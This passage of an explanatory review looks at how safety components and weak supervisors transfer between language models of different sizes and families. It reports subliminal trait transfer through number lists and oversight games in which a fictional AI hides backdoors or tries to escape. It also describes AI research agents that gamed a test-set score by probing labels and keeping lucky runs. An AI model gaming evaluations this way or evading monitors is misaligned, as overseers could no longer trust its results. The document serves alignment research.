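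The researchers then moved the vectors between the base, chat and maths versions of a model, all the same size. They expressed the result as a share of the improvement the receiving model got from its own vectors. Over 14 transfers, the share ranged from −0.34 to 0.94 and averaged 0.37. The −0.34 means vectors from the maths version of Qwen2.5-7B made the chat version worse.

Vectors transferred better from base models to the chat models trained from them than in the opposite direction. In three pairs, the base model's vector gave the chat model 94, 55 and 74 percent of the improvement it got from its own vector. In the opposite direction, the shares were 38, 36 and 28 percent. This may be because chat training preserves most of what a base model's vector relies on, but adds behaviour that a chat model's vector relies on. If safety vectors follow the same pattern, a developer would do better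 to build them on the base model and transfer them to the chat model.

Some of the loss may come from differences in how the models begin their answers, rather than in how they represent reasoning. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its main effect was to make answers begin with "To". Adding that word to the end of each prompt produced about three quarters of the vector's gain. A vector that corrects how one model begins its answers will be of little use to a variant that already begins them well. A common ancestor therefore gives a vector a good chance of having some effect, but doesn't reliably predict the size of that effect.

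### A trait hidden in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, one model picks up another's preference from output that appears unrelated to that preference. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen2.5-7B chat model, the teacher, that it loved cats and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any lists with an apparent link to cats, fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the rest, and asked the student 50 questions about its favourite animal.

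A student that started as the same 7B model as its teacher named cats 67.7 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent before training. Students of other sizes from the same family hardly changed.

| Student | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |

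Similar size is not enough for a preference to pass from teacher to student. Blank and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-7B with OLMo-3-7B, a model of similar size from another family, and no preference for cats, dogs or tigers passed in either direction. The table on its own suggests that size must match, but the results together fit the idea that teacher and student need a common ancestor, which the different sizes of Qwen2.5 also lack.

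Blank and colleagues explain the effect with steering vectors. The instruction to love cats acts much like adding a vector v to the teacher's activations. The vector also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. In simplified form, let a matrix T turn a change in the teacher's activations into a change in its logits for numbers, and let S do the same for the student. Training on the lists looks for a change u in the student's activations such that

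S · u ≈ T · v

If the student starts as the same model, S equals T, so u = v is a solution. The student then acquires the cat vector along with its side effects on numbers. In a different model, the change that reproduces those side effects may be unrelated to cats. Experiments on the students support this account. The direction they learned was closely aligned with v, and adding it to an untrained copy of the model made that copy favour cats too.

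This failure across sizes is consistent with the success of fitted maps. The text used to fit a map shows where each model represents a concept, but the number lists contain only the side effects of v on numbers, which differ from model to model. A mapped vector can therefore work in a model that would learn nothing about cats from the lists.

The size comparison covers only one trait. The effect also appeared only when Blank and colleagues trained a small set of weights added to the student, not when they updated all the weights. Even with the matching 7B student, results varied a lot between repeated runs.

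### Guides from another family

Decoding experts are the clearest case in which models need neither similar sizes nor related training. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* also removes proxy-tuning's need for a shared vocabulary by converting every model's predictions into bytes, the small units in which computers store text.

Suppose the text so far ends in "hypot". The method lists the valid token sequences that spell out this text and may run past its end, such as those for "hypothesis" and "hypotenuse". It then adds up the probabilities of all sequences with the same next byte. If the sequences that continue with "h" have a total probability of 0.7, the model's probability for "h" is 0.7. Every model now chooses from the same short list of bytes, so the system can apply the usual difference between a tuned and an untuned small model. This is slower, because the system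 has to choose each byte separately and an average English token contains about 4.5 characters.

The researchers used a pair of OLMo 2 1B models to steer an untuned Llama-3.1-8B. On school maths problems, Llama scored 55.3 percent alone and the tuned 1B model scored 51.9, but together they scored 76.6. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama scored 27.8 percent and the tuned 1B model 35.2, while the combination scored 59.5. Llama's MMLU score was close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so some of that gain probably came from learning to state answers in the required form. That is less likely to explain the maths gain, because the maths prompts already contained five worked examples. The researchers didn't compare the combination with a directly tuned Llama model, and they didn't test safety.

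Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, avoid the vocabulary problem by having the small models read the host's text. The host writes several short continuations, and a small pair scores each by the same implicit reward as in proxy-tuning, which is higher the more probable tuning made the text. The system extends the most promising continuations, explores more widely where the host is uncertain, and finally chooses among the finished answers by the same kind of comparison. All the words come from the host. Ding and colleagues show that the small pair will rank answers in the same order as the host's own ideal tuning would if

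π_small ∝ (π_large)^a

for both the tuned and untuned models, with the same positive number a. Their derivation doesn't require the models to share a family, but real models will satisfy the condition only approximately.

The table shows how much a Llama-3.2-1B pair and a Qwen2.5-0.5B pair each changed the host's score for following instructions, as graded by a separate reward model. The differences are calculated from the published scores.

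| Host | Llama 1B pair | Qwen 0.5B pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +0.58 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.16 | +0.03 |
| Llama-2-7B | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B chat | +0.22 | −0.06 |
| Tulu-2-7B | +0.85 | +0.59 |
| Tulu-2-7B DPO | +0.23 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.43 | +0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +0.06 | −0.31 |

The Llama pair did better than the Qwen pair with both Qwen hosts, and the Qwen pair did most harm to a host from its own family. Neither result would be expected if a shared family were important here. A likely reason is that tuning had changed the small Llama model more. Tuning raised its score from −0.82 to 0.64 on the same reward model, compared with 0.35 to 0.58 for the small Qwen model. The Llama pair was also twice as large. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already scored 1.45 alone, so a guide that scored 0.58 could do little to improve it.

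### Gene representations moved between four hosts

Fitted maps also seem to work across both size and family. The widest set of pairings is in a biology paper, *Inter-Model Semantic Hub* (Fatehi, 2026). It uses a linear map to place a DNA model's representation of a gene in a language model's early layers, where the language model would normally represent the gene's name and description. The language model can then answer some questions about a gene it received only as DNA. On five-option questions, accuracy rose from about 20 percent (chance) to between 37 and 46 percent.

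Fatehi then fitted further maps between four language models: Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.6-27B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. These maps used only the names and descriptions of genes. Neither model size nor model family made a visible difference. In all 12 pairings, a gene representation built for one model and mapped to another gave a gain within 0.9 percentage points of the gain from the receiving model's own representation. For example, the 27B model gained 26.4 points with a representation mapped from the 4B model and 26.1 with its own.

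A more restricted map, which could only rotate and uniformly scale the activations, worked about as well between language models. It kept only 39 to 65 percent of the gain when mapping from the DNA model to a language model. Language models from different makers thus appear to arrange these concepts in much the same way, perhaps because they all learn from human text. Shared training matters in that broad sense, but coming from the same model family adds little.

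The maps carried information about which gene the DNA belonged to, and the experiment didn't involve safety or steering. It was also a favourable case, because Fatehi fitted the maps on the same kind of text they were tested on. Refusal directions lost much of their effect when the fitting text left out harmful requests. The gene results are therefore evidence that good maps exist between unrelated models, but a developer still has to find suitable text to fit a map for a safety concept.

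### What each component needs from its host

A developer can attach a probe or steering vector unchanged only if the new model has the same width as the original and, as far as anyone has shown, shares an ancestor with it. If the developer instead fits a map between the two models' activations, the evidence no longer favours related models or models of similar size. The result then depends on whether the text used to fit the map covers the concept. The developer still has to set the probe's threshold or the vector's strength on the new model.

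Decoding experts can work with a host from a different model family, but the two need a common unit of text, which can be a token, a byte or a whole passage. The experts still tend to close less of the gap when the host is much larger.

Text guards need only readable text, so the host model's lineage matters only if it changes what the host writes. A reward model that only selects answers can come from any model family. When a reward model is used to train a policy, its lineage does matter, as Malik and colleagues found, but whether larger policies also need larger reward models remains open.

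### Separating size from ancestry

No experiment has tested a component on models that differ in size but come from the same original model. Developers can make such models by pruning, which removes parts of a trained model. Removing whole layers is especially useful because it leaves the width unchanged, so a vector or probe can attach to the smaller model without a map.

An experiment could start with one base model of about 2 billion parameters and build a refusal vector and a harm probe on it. It would then need four other models, all with the same width and tokenizer:

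| Model | Size | Relation to the source |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full | Further training of the same weights |
| B | Half | Half the layers removed, then the same further training |
| C | Full | Same pretraining data, new random weights |
| D | Half | Same pretraining data, new random weights |

Let K be the reused component's effect on a model, as a fraction of the effect of a component built for that model. The most informative comparison is between B and C. If K(B) is higher than K(C), a common ancestor matters more than similar size, and if it is lower, the reverse is true. The difference K(A) − K(B) measures how much of the effect is lost when the size is halved and the ancestor stays the same, although some of that loss may come from pruning damage. The result on D shows whether the effects of the two kinds of difference are additive.

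The researchers should run every test with and without a fitted map, because a map may remove the effect of ancestry. They should also test several safety concepts, since some directions transfer much better than others. Finally, they could fine-tune each model on number lists from the source model. If B picked up the hidden trait and C did not, the failures across sizes of Qwen2.5 would have come from the models' separate starting weights, not their size.

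## What reuse implies for weak supervisors of stronger models

A 4B guard attached to a 70B host is a small example of a weaker system supervising a stronger one. Researchers study this arrangement because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The reuse experiments have different implications for that problem depending on how developers use the weaker system.

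One option is to attach the weak safety component to the stronger model permanently, but then the component's own ability limits every judgement it makes. A guard that can't recognise a dangerous chemistry answer will keep missing such answers, however capable the host model is. The other option is to use the component's labels or scores to train a larger model that then runs without it. The larger model can end up better than the component, but an audit of the component doesn't cover the larger model.

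Decoding experts are a mixed case. They stay attached to the host model, but the host also contributes to how every token is chosen, so the combination can do better than the expert alone.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. Another copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct labels, served as the ceiling. The result of the experiment is the performance gap recovered:

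performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent. A student that scores 70 percent has recovered half of the gap, while one that copies its supervisor exactly scores 60 percent and recovers none of it.

The models shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 language classification tasks, on chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and on the human preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

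| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | Most helpful change |
|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A term that rewards confidence, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were close in size | Training models of intermediate size in turn |
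| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training the student on the text of the answers first, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The reward-modelling result matters most here because the student in that task is itself a potential safety component. Larger reward models tend to train better policies, so a developer with a trusted small reward model might use it to label data for a bigger one instead of collecting more human preferences. In this experiment, doing so recovered only about a tenth of the benefit of training the bigger model on human preferences. Burns and colleagues measured only accuracy on fixed pairs of answers and didn't train policies against the new reward models, so the result doesn't show how well those models would resist overoptimization.

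### Why a student can surpass its supervisor

Burns and colleagues' proposed explanation is that pretraining has already given the large model a good representation of the task. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably also represents whether the code does what the user asked. The weak labels only have to indicate which of the model's representations to use, and labels that are mostly right may be enough.

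Two of their measurements support this. Larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, although the training rewarded agreement. Fine-tuning the large model on weak labels, despite their errors, also made the correct answer easier to read from its final activations. Linear probes trained on those activations with correct labels were right 72 percent of the time before the fine-tuning and 78 percent after it. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 percent.

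Students still copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the peak would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

The confidence term counters copying by strengthening the student's own predictions, even when they contradict the weak label. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, tried several ways to improve the basic method and found that only this term showed possible signs of consistent improvement. The term is risky in safety work because it also strengthens predictions that are confident and wrong.

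Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about human supervisors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they could copy human errors more easily than the student models in the experiments copied a small model's errors. Pretraining data also contains human answers to many of the test tasks, and abilities beyond the human level may be harder to bring out. The first concern seems less serious for a small safety component, since ordinary text contains few examples of any particular component's mistakes.

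### The same scores measured from a higher floor

Proxy-tuning looks less impressive by this measure than by the gap closed. On arithmetic, for example, the steered 70B host recovered 31 percent, which is (32.0 − 23.0) / (51.8 − 23.0). The table compares the two measures across tests with a 70B host, using Liu and colleagues' published scores. The "specialist" rows use a 7B expert trained only for the task being tested.

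| Test | 7B tuned alone | 70B steered | 70B tuned | Gap closed | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 70% |
| Arithmetic | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 31% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 27% |
| Trivia, specialist | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% | 95% |
| Arithmetic, specialist | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% | 49% |
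| Short Python tasks, specialist | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% | 9% |
| Data-science code, specialist | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% | −21% |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | Undefined |

The higher floor lowers every score, but by very different amounts. On trivia, the host supplied almost everything the 7B expert lacked. Recovery is negative on data-science code, even though the gap closed there suggests a modest success.

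The ratio is undefined for toxicity because the 7B chat model's perfect score left no gap to recover. It is also meaningless for written TruthfulQA answers, because the 7B chat model scored higher (81.3) than the 70B one (79.6). The toxicity result shows that a small model can pass on a judgement it can already make. Evidence of oversight beyond its ability would require cases that the 7B chat model gets wrong and the 70B chat model gets right.

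The choice of floor can reverse the apparent effect of host size. With the arithmetic specialist, the gap closed falls from 84 percent for a 13B host to 76 percent for a 70B host, but the performance gap recovered rises from 32 to 49 percent. The larger host falls further short of direct tuning but adds more to what the small expert could do alone. A developer needs the gap closed to decide whether to tune the large model, and the performance gap recovered to decide whether to run the small model by itself.

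### Teaching with what tuning changed

Proxy-tuning must run both small models for every token the larger model generates. Some newer methods instead use the difference between the two small models as a training signal, so that the larger model can later run alone.

Direct On-Policy Distillation, which researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance introduced in July 2026, does this for reinforcement learning. They first train a small model by reinforcement learning, which is cheaper than training a large one. The larger student then writes its own answers, and each token y_t earns the reward

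log π_after(y_t) − log π_before(y_t)

where the two probabilities come from the small model after and before its training. This is the same implicit reward as in proxy-tuning, but the student learns from it by changing its weights.

In one test on AIME 2024 competition problems, the trained 1.5B model scored 51.3 and the 7B student started at 56.7. Training the student to imitate the small model's predictions lowered its score to about 50, while training it on the difference raised its score to 63.1. Imitation passed on the small model's limits as well as its gains, whereas training on the difference passed on mainly the gains.

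The researchers also report that the method did better than training the student directly with reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. But a program can check the answers to maths problems, so the small model had learned from a reliable reward. Safety rewards are rarely that reliable. If the small model had learned to exploit a flaw in the reward, for example by refusing everything, the student would learn to do the same from the difference.

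*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses the small pair to write better training examples. Normally the small tuned model would write each answer by itself. Here the system scores its likely next tokens by

(1 − α) · log(π_tuned / π_untuned) + α · log π_tuned

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary generation. Lower values favour tokens that tuning made more likely, and values from 0 to 0.5 gave the best answers. The larger student first trains on these answers, then learns to prefer them to its own. With 3B models as teachers and 7B and 8B chat models as students, the method improved instruction-following scores by an average of about 16.5 percent over the starting models.

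The second stage assumes that the small pair's answer is better than the student's. The paper's justification is that the small pair's answer has the higher implicit reward on average, but that reward also comes from the small pair. On questions that a 3B model can't judge, the method could therefore teach the student to prefer the worse answer.

### A small teacher that is better at one thing

For safety, the most relevant of the recent distillation methods is the one in *Can Native Safety Travel?* Its teacher is SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers rewrote risky web pages in its pretraining data as safe explanations, refusals and educational articles. The student writes an answer to a safety prompt, and at each token the training reduces

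Σ p(v) · log[p(v) / q(v)]

where p is the student's probability for token v and q is the teacher's. The sum runs over the student's most probable tokens. It is large when the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely, so the teacher corrects the student's own mistakes instead of only showing it good answers.

The main test measured how well safety survived later fine-tuning on school maths problems. This fine-tuning raised the attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points for the distilled student and by 11.6 points for a model with conventional safety training. The student averaged 48.2 percent on three tests of general ability, while the teacher averaged 27.4 percent after the same final safety training.

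However, both teacher and student had 1.7 billion parameters in that comparison, so the figures don't measure transfer to a larger model. The paper also reports that the teacher improved 3B and 8B Llama models, the larger nearly five times the teacher's size. The models didn't need to share a tokenizer, because the method can align different vocabularies.

Imitating the small model worked here, although it had hurt the 7B student in maths. This is probably because SafeLM, though weak in general, was better than its students at the behaviour being taught, and because the training used only safety prompts. The result supports building safety into a small model once and using that model to teach others, but it doesn't show that a teacher can correct mistakes it would make itself.

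### Learning from a small model's failures

In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) use small models' mistakes, rather than their advice, to guide larger ones. They had Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters answer about 15,000 maths questions, five times each. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a critique of every wrong answer and labelled the type of mistake. When a larger Qwen2.5 model receives a new question, its prompt includes up to five of these wrong answers with their critiques, chosen to cover the most common types of mistake. The method doesn't change any model's weights.

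The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH. The voting figures are the best results from having the model answer several times and taking the most common answer.

| Host | Five ordinary examples | Five critiques | Best result from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.3 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.5 | 84.0 | 83.2 |

On three sets of harder competition problems, critiques and voting performed about equally well, but critiques used fewer tokens. For the 32B host, critiques required one answer and about 3,800 tokens per question, compared with about 5,400 tokens for voting among seven answers.

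Wu and colleagues argue that the method works because small and large models in a family make similar types of mistakes in similar proportions. The models may still fail on different questions, and the 72B model fails on far fewer. The small models also didn't act as supervisors, since the training data supplied the correct answers and a separate model wrote the critiques. If mistakes are similar across sizes, that helps with writing prompts but makes oversight harder, because a small model is then less likely to notice the errors of larger models in its family.

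### When supervisor and student make the same mistakes

How many errors a supervisor can catch depends on which questions it gets wrong, not just how many. Suppose a supervisor and a stronger model each get 10 percent of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the supervisor will be wrong on only a tenth of the questions the stronger model gets wrong. If they always fail on the same questions, the supervisor can't catch any of the stronger model's errors.

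Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap. Their starting point is an existing formula,

κ = (c_observed − c_expected) / (1 − c_expected)

where c_observed is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_expected is the share that independent errors would produce. In the example, c_expected is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the models match on 91 percent of questions, κ is 0.5, and the supervisor shares 55 percent of the stronger model's errors instead of 10 percent. The researchers' own version also takes account of the models' probabilities and of whether two wrong answers are the same.

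In the first experiment, nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model scored 41 percent on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51 percent.

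The second test repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. The table shows average accuracy over 15 language tasks, calculated from the published differences.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

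The students recovered 46 percent of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. They gained more on tasks where their errors differed more from the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. The correlation shrank to −0.35 when differences in accuracy between the two models were held constant. Goel and colleagues conclude that the supervisor sometimes passes on knowledge the student lacks, as well as drawing out what the student already has. Students trained on the supervisor's labels correctly answered 42 percent of the questions that the supervisor got right and students trained on correct labels got wrong. Some of these answers may have been lucky, since the tasks have only two options.

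A supervisor from a different family may therefore catch more errors than one from the same family. This conflicts with Malik and colleagues' finding that a reward model trains a policy better when both started from the same model. The two results concern different kinds of training, but a developer may still have to choose between a component that fits the host well and one that makes different mistakes. If the components only have to flag text, using both is a reasonable compromise.

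Finding independent supervisors may also become harder. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers. The errors of the more accurate models were more alike. All these results are correlations from multiple-choice tests, so they don't prove that similarity causes poor oversight.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

The main argument for optimism about weak supervisors is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A person who can't write a proof may be able to follow one, and a small model may recognise a harmful plan that it couldn't have written. If so, a judge can be useful on tasks well beyond those it could do itself.

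Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* with four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They had many language models play both roles and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

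| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of general ability on the overseer | Effect on the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Strong improvement | Improvement, but less |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Improvement | Almost none |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Little improvement | Strong improvement |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Improvement | Almost none |

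In three of the games, general ability helped the overseer more than the opponent, which supports the optimistic view. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents did win more often, but this was because more of their programs worked, not because they were better at hiding a flaw.

The last column matters most for a reused component, because the overseer stays the same while the host improves. As its opponents improved, a fixed judge's performance would fall only a little in Debate and Wargames, but more in Mafia and Backdoor Code. Replacing the judge with a larger one would help least in Backdoor Code. Whether the judge has to grow with the model it supervises seems to depend on the task, so results from one game are a poor guide to another.

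Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 rating points above the first overseer. On Chatbot Arena, a lead of that size means people should prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The estimated success rates were 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. The Debate rate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half of the time.

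These estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the target is 500 points stronger in general ability and 300 points stronger at the game, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. A single step succeeds 15 percent of the time. With two steps, each succeeds about 43 percent of the time, so the overall chance is 0.43 × 0.43, or 18 percent. With three steps, the overall chance falls to 16 percent.

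The results of the earlier experiments by Burns and colleagues were similarly mixed. Intermediate models helped in chess, where wide gaps had been the problem, but only slightly in the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. There is therefore little evidence so far to support a chain of reward models, each training the next larger one.

In the games, the models were following instructions to play an opponent, and escaping in a story is very different from escaping in practice. The success rates also assume that the fitted trends continue in a straight line. The results suggest that wide capability gaps make oversight harder, but the exact percentages shouldn't guide decisions about a real guard.

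### AI agents that searched for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, trained models and shared their findings. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. In 2023, plain fine-tuning had recovered only about 10 percent of the gap on this kind of task.

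Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23 percent. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also recovered 94 percent on maths and 47 percent on code, after the researchers adjusted its settings but not its design. The second method they tried recovered 75 percent on maths and made the results on code worse.

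One successful idea was to estimate how far to trust each weak label. The method combines the label with the strong model's own opinion, using Bayes' rule:

P(A is better | weak label) ∝ P(weak label | A is better) · P(A is better)

Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80 percent chance of being better, but the weak supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right on 60 percent of similar examples, the chance that A is better is still 73 percent. If it is right on 90 percent, the chance falls to 31 percent. The method estimates the supervisor's reliability from features such as its confidence and how often the two models agree, and it recovered 78 percent of the gap.

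Wen and colleagues tried this same method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it is the one that scored 78 percent, so the method that scored 97 percent remains untested at that scale. Wen and colleagues think the trial failed because the large model's initial preferences, which they measured in a very simple way, were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect better measurement would help.

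The agents' scores also need some caution because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting score, so they were partly optimizing for the test set. Some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Others changed one prediction at a time to discover the correct labels from the score. In the maths task, one agent ignored the supervisor and chose the most common answer to each problem. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The results on maths and code are more convincing than the 97 percent, because the agents had developed the methods on a different dataset.

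Even a properly run search of this kind uses correct labels to calculate its score. A developer who wants to supervise a model on tasks too hard for people to judge won't have such labels, and will have to choose a method on easier tasks and hope it still works on the harder ones.

A follow-up suggests that training recipes can carry over to somewhat larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents search for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks, in models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The best methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the researchers had to train each larger model again. The agents couldn't use a stronger model to generate training data, but they had benchmarks to measure success, so this wasn't supervision by a weak model.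 Anthropic notes that the researchers didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and leaves production models to future work.
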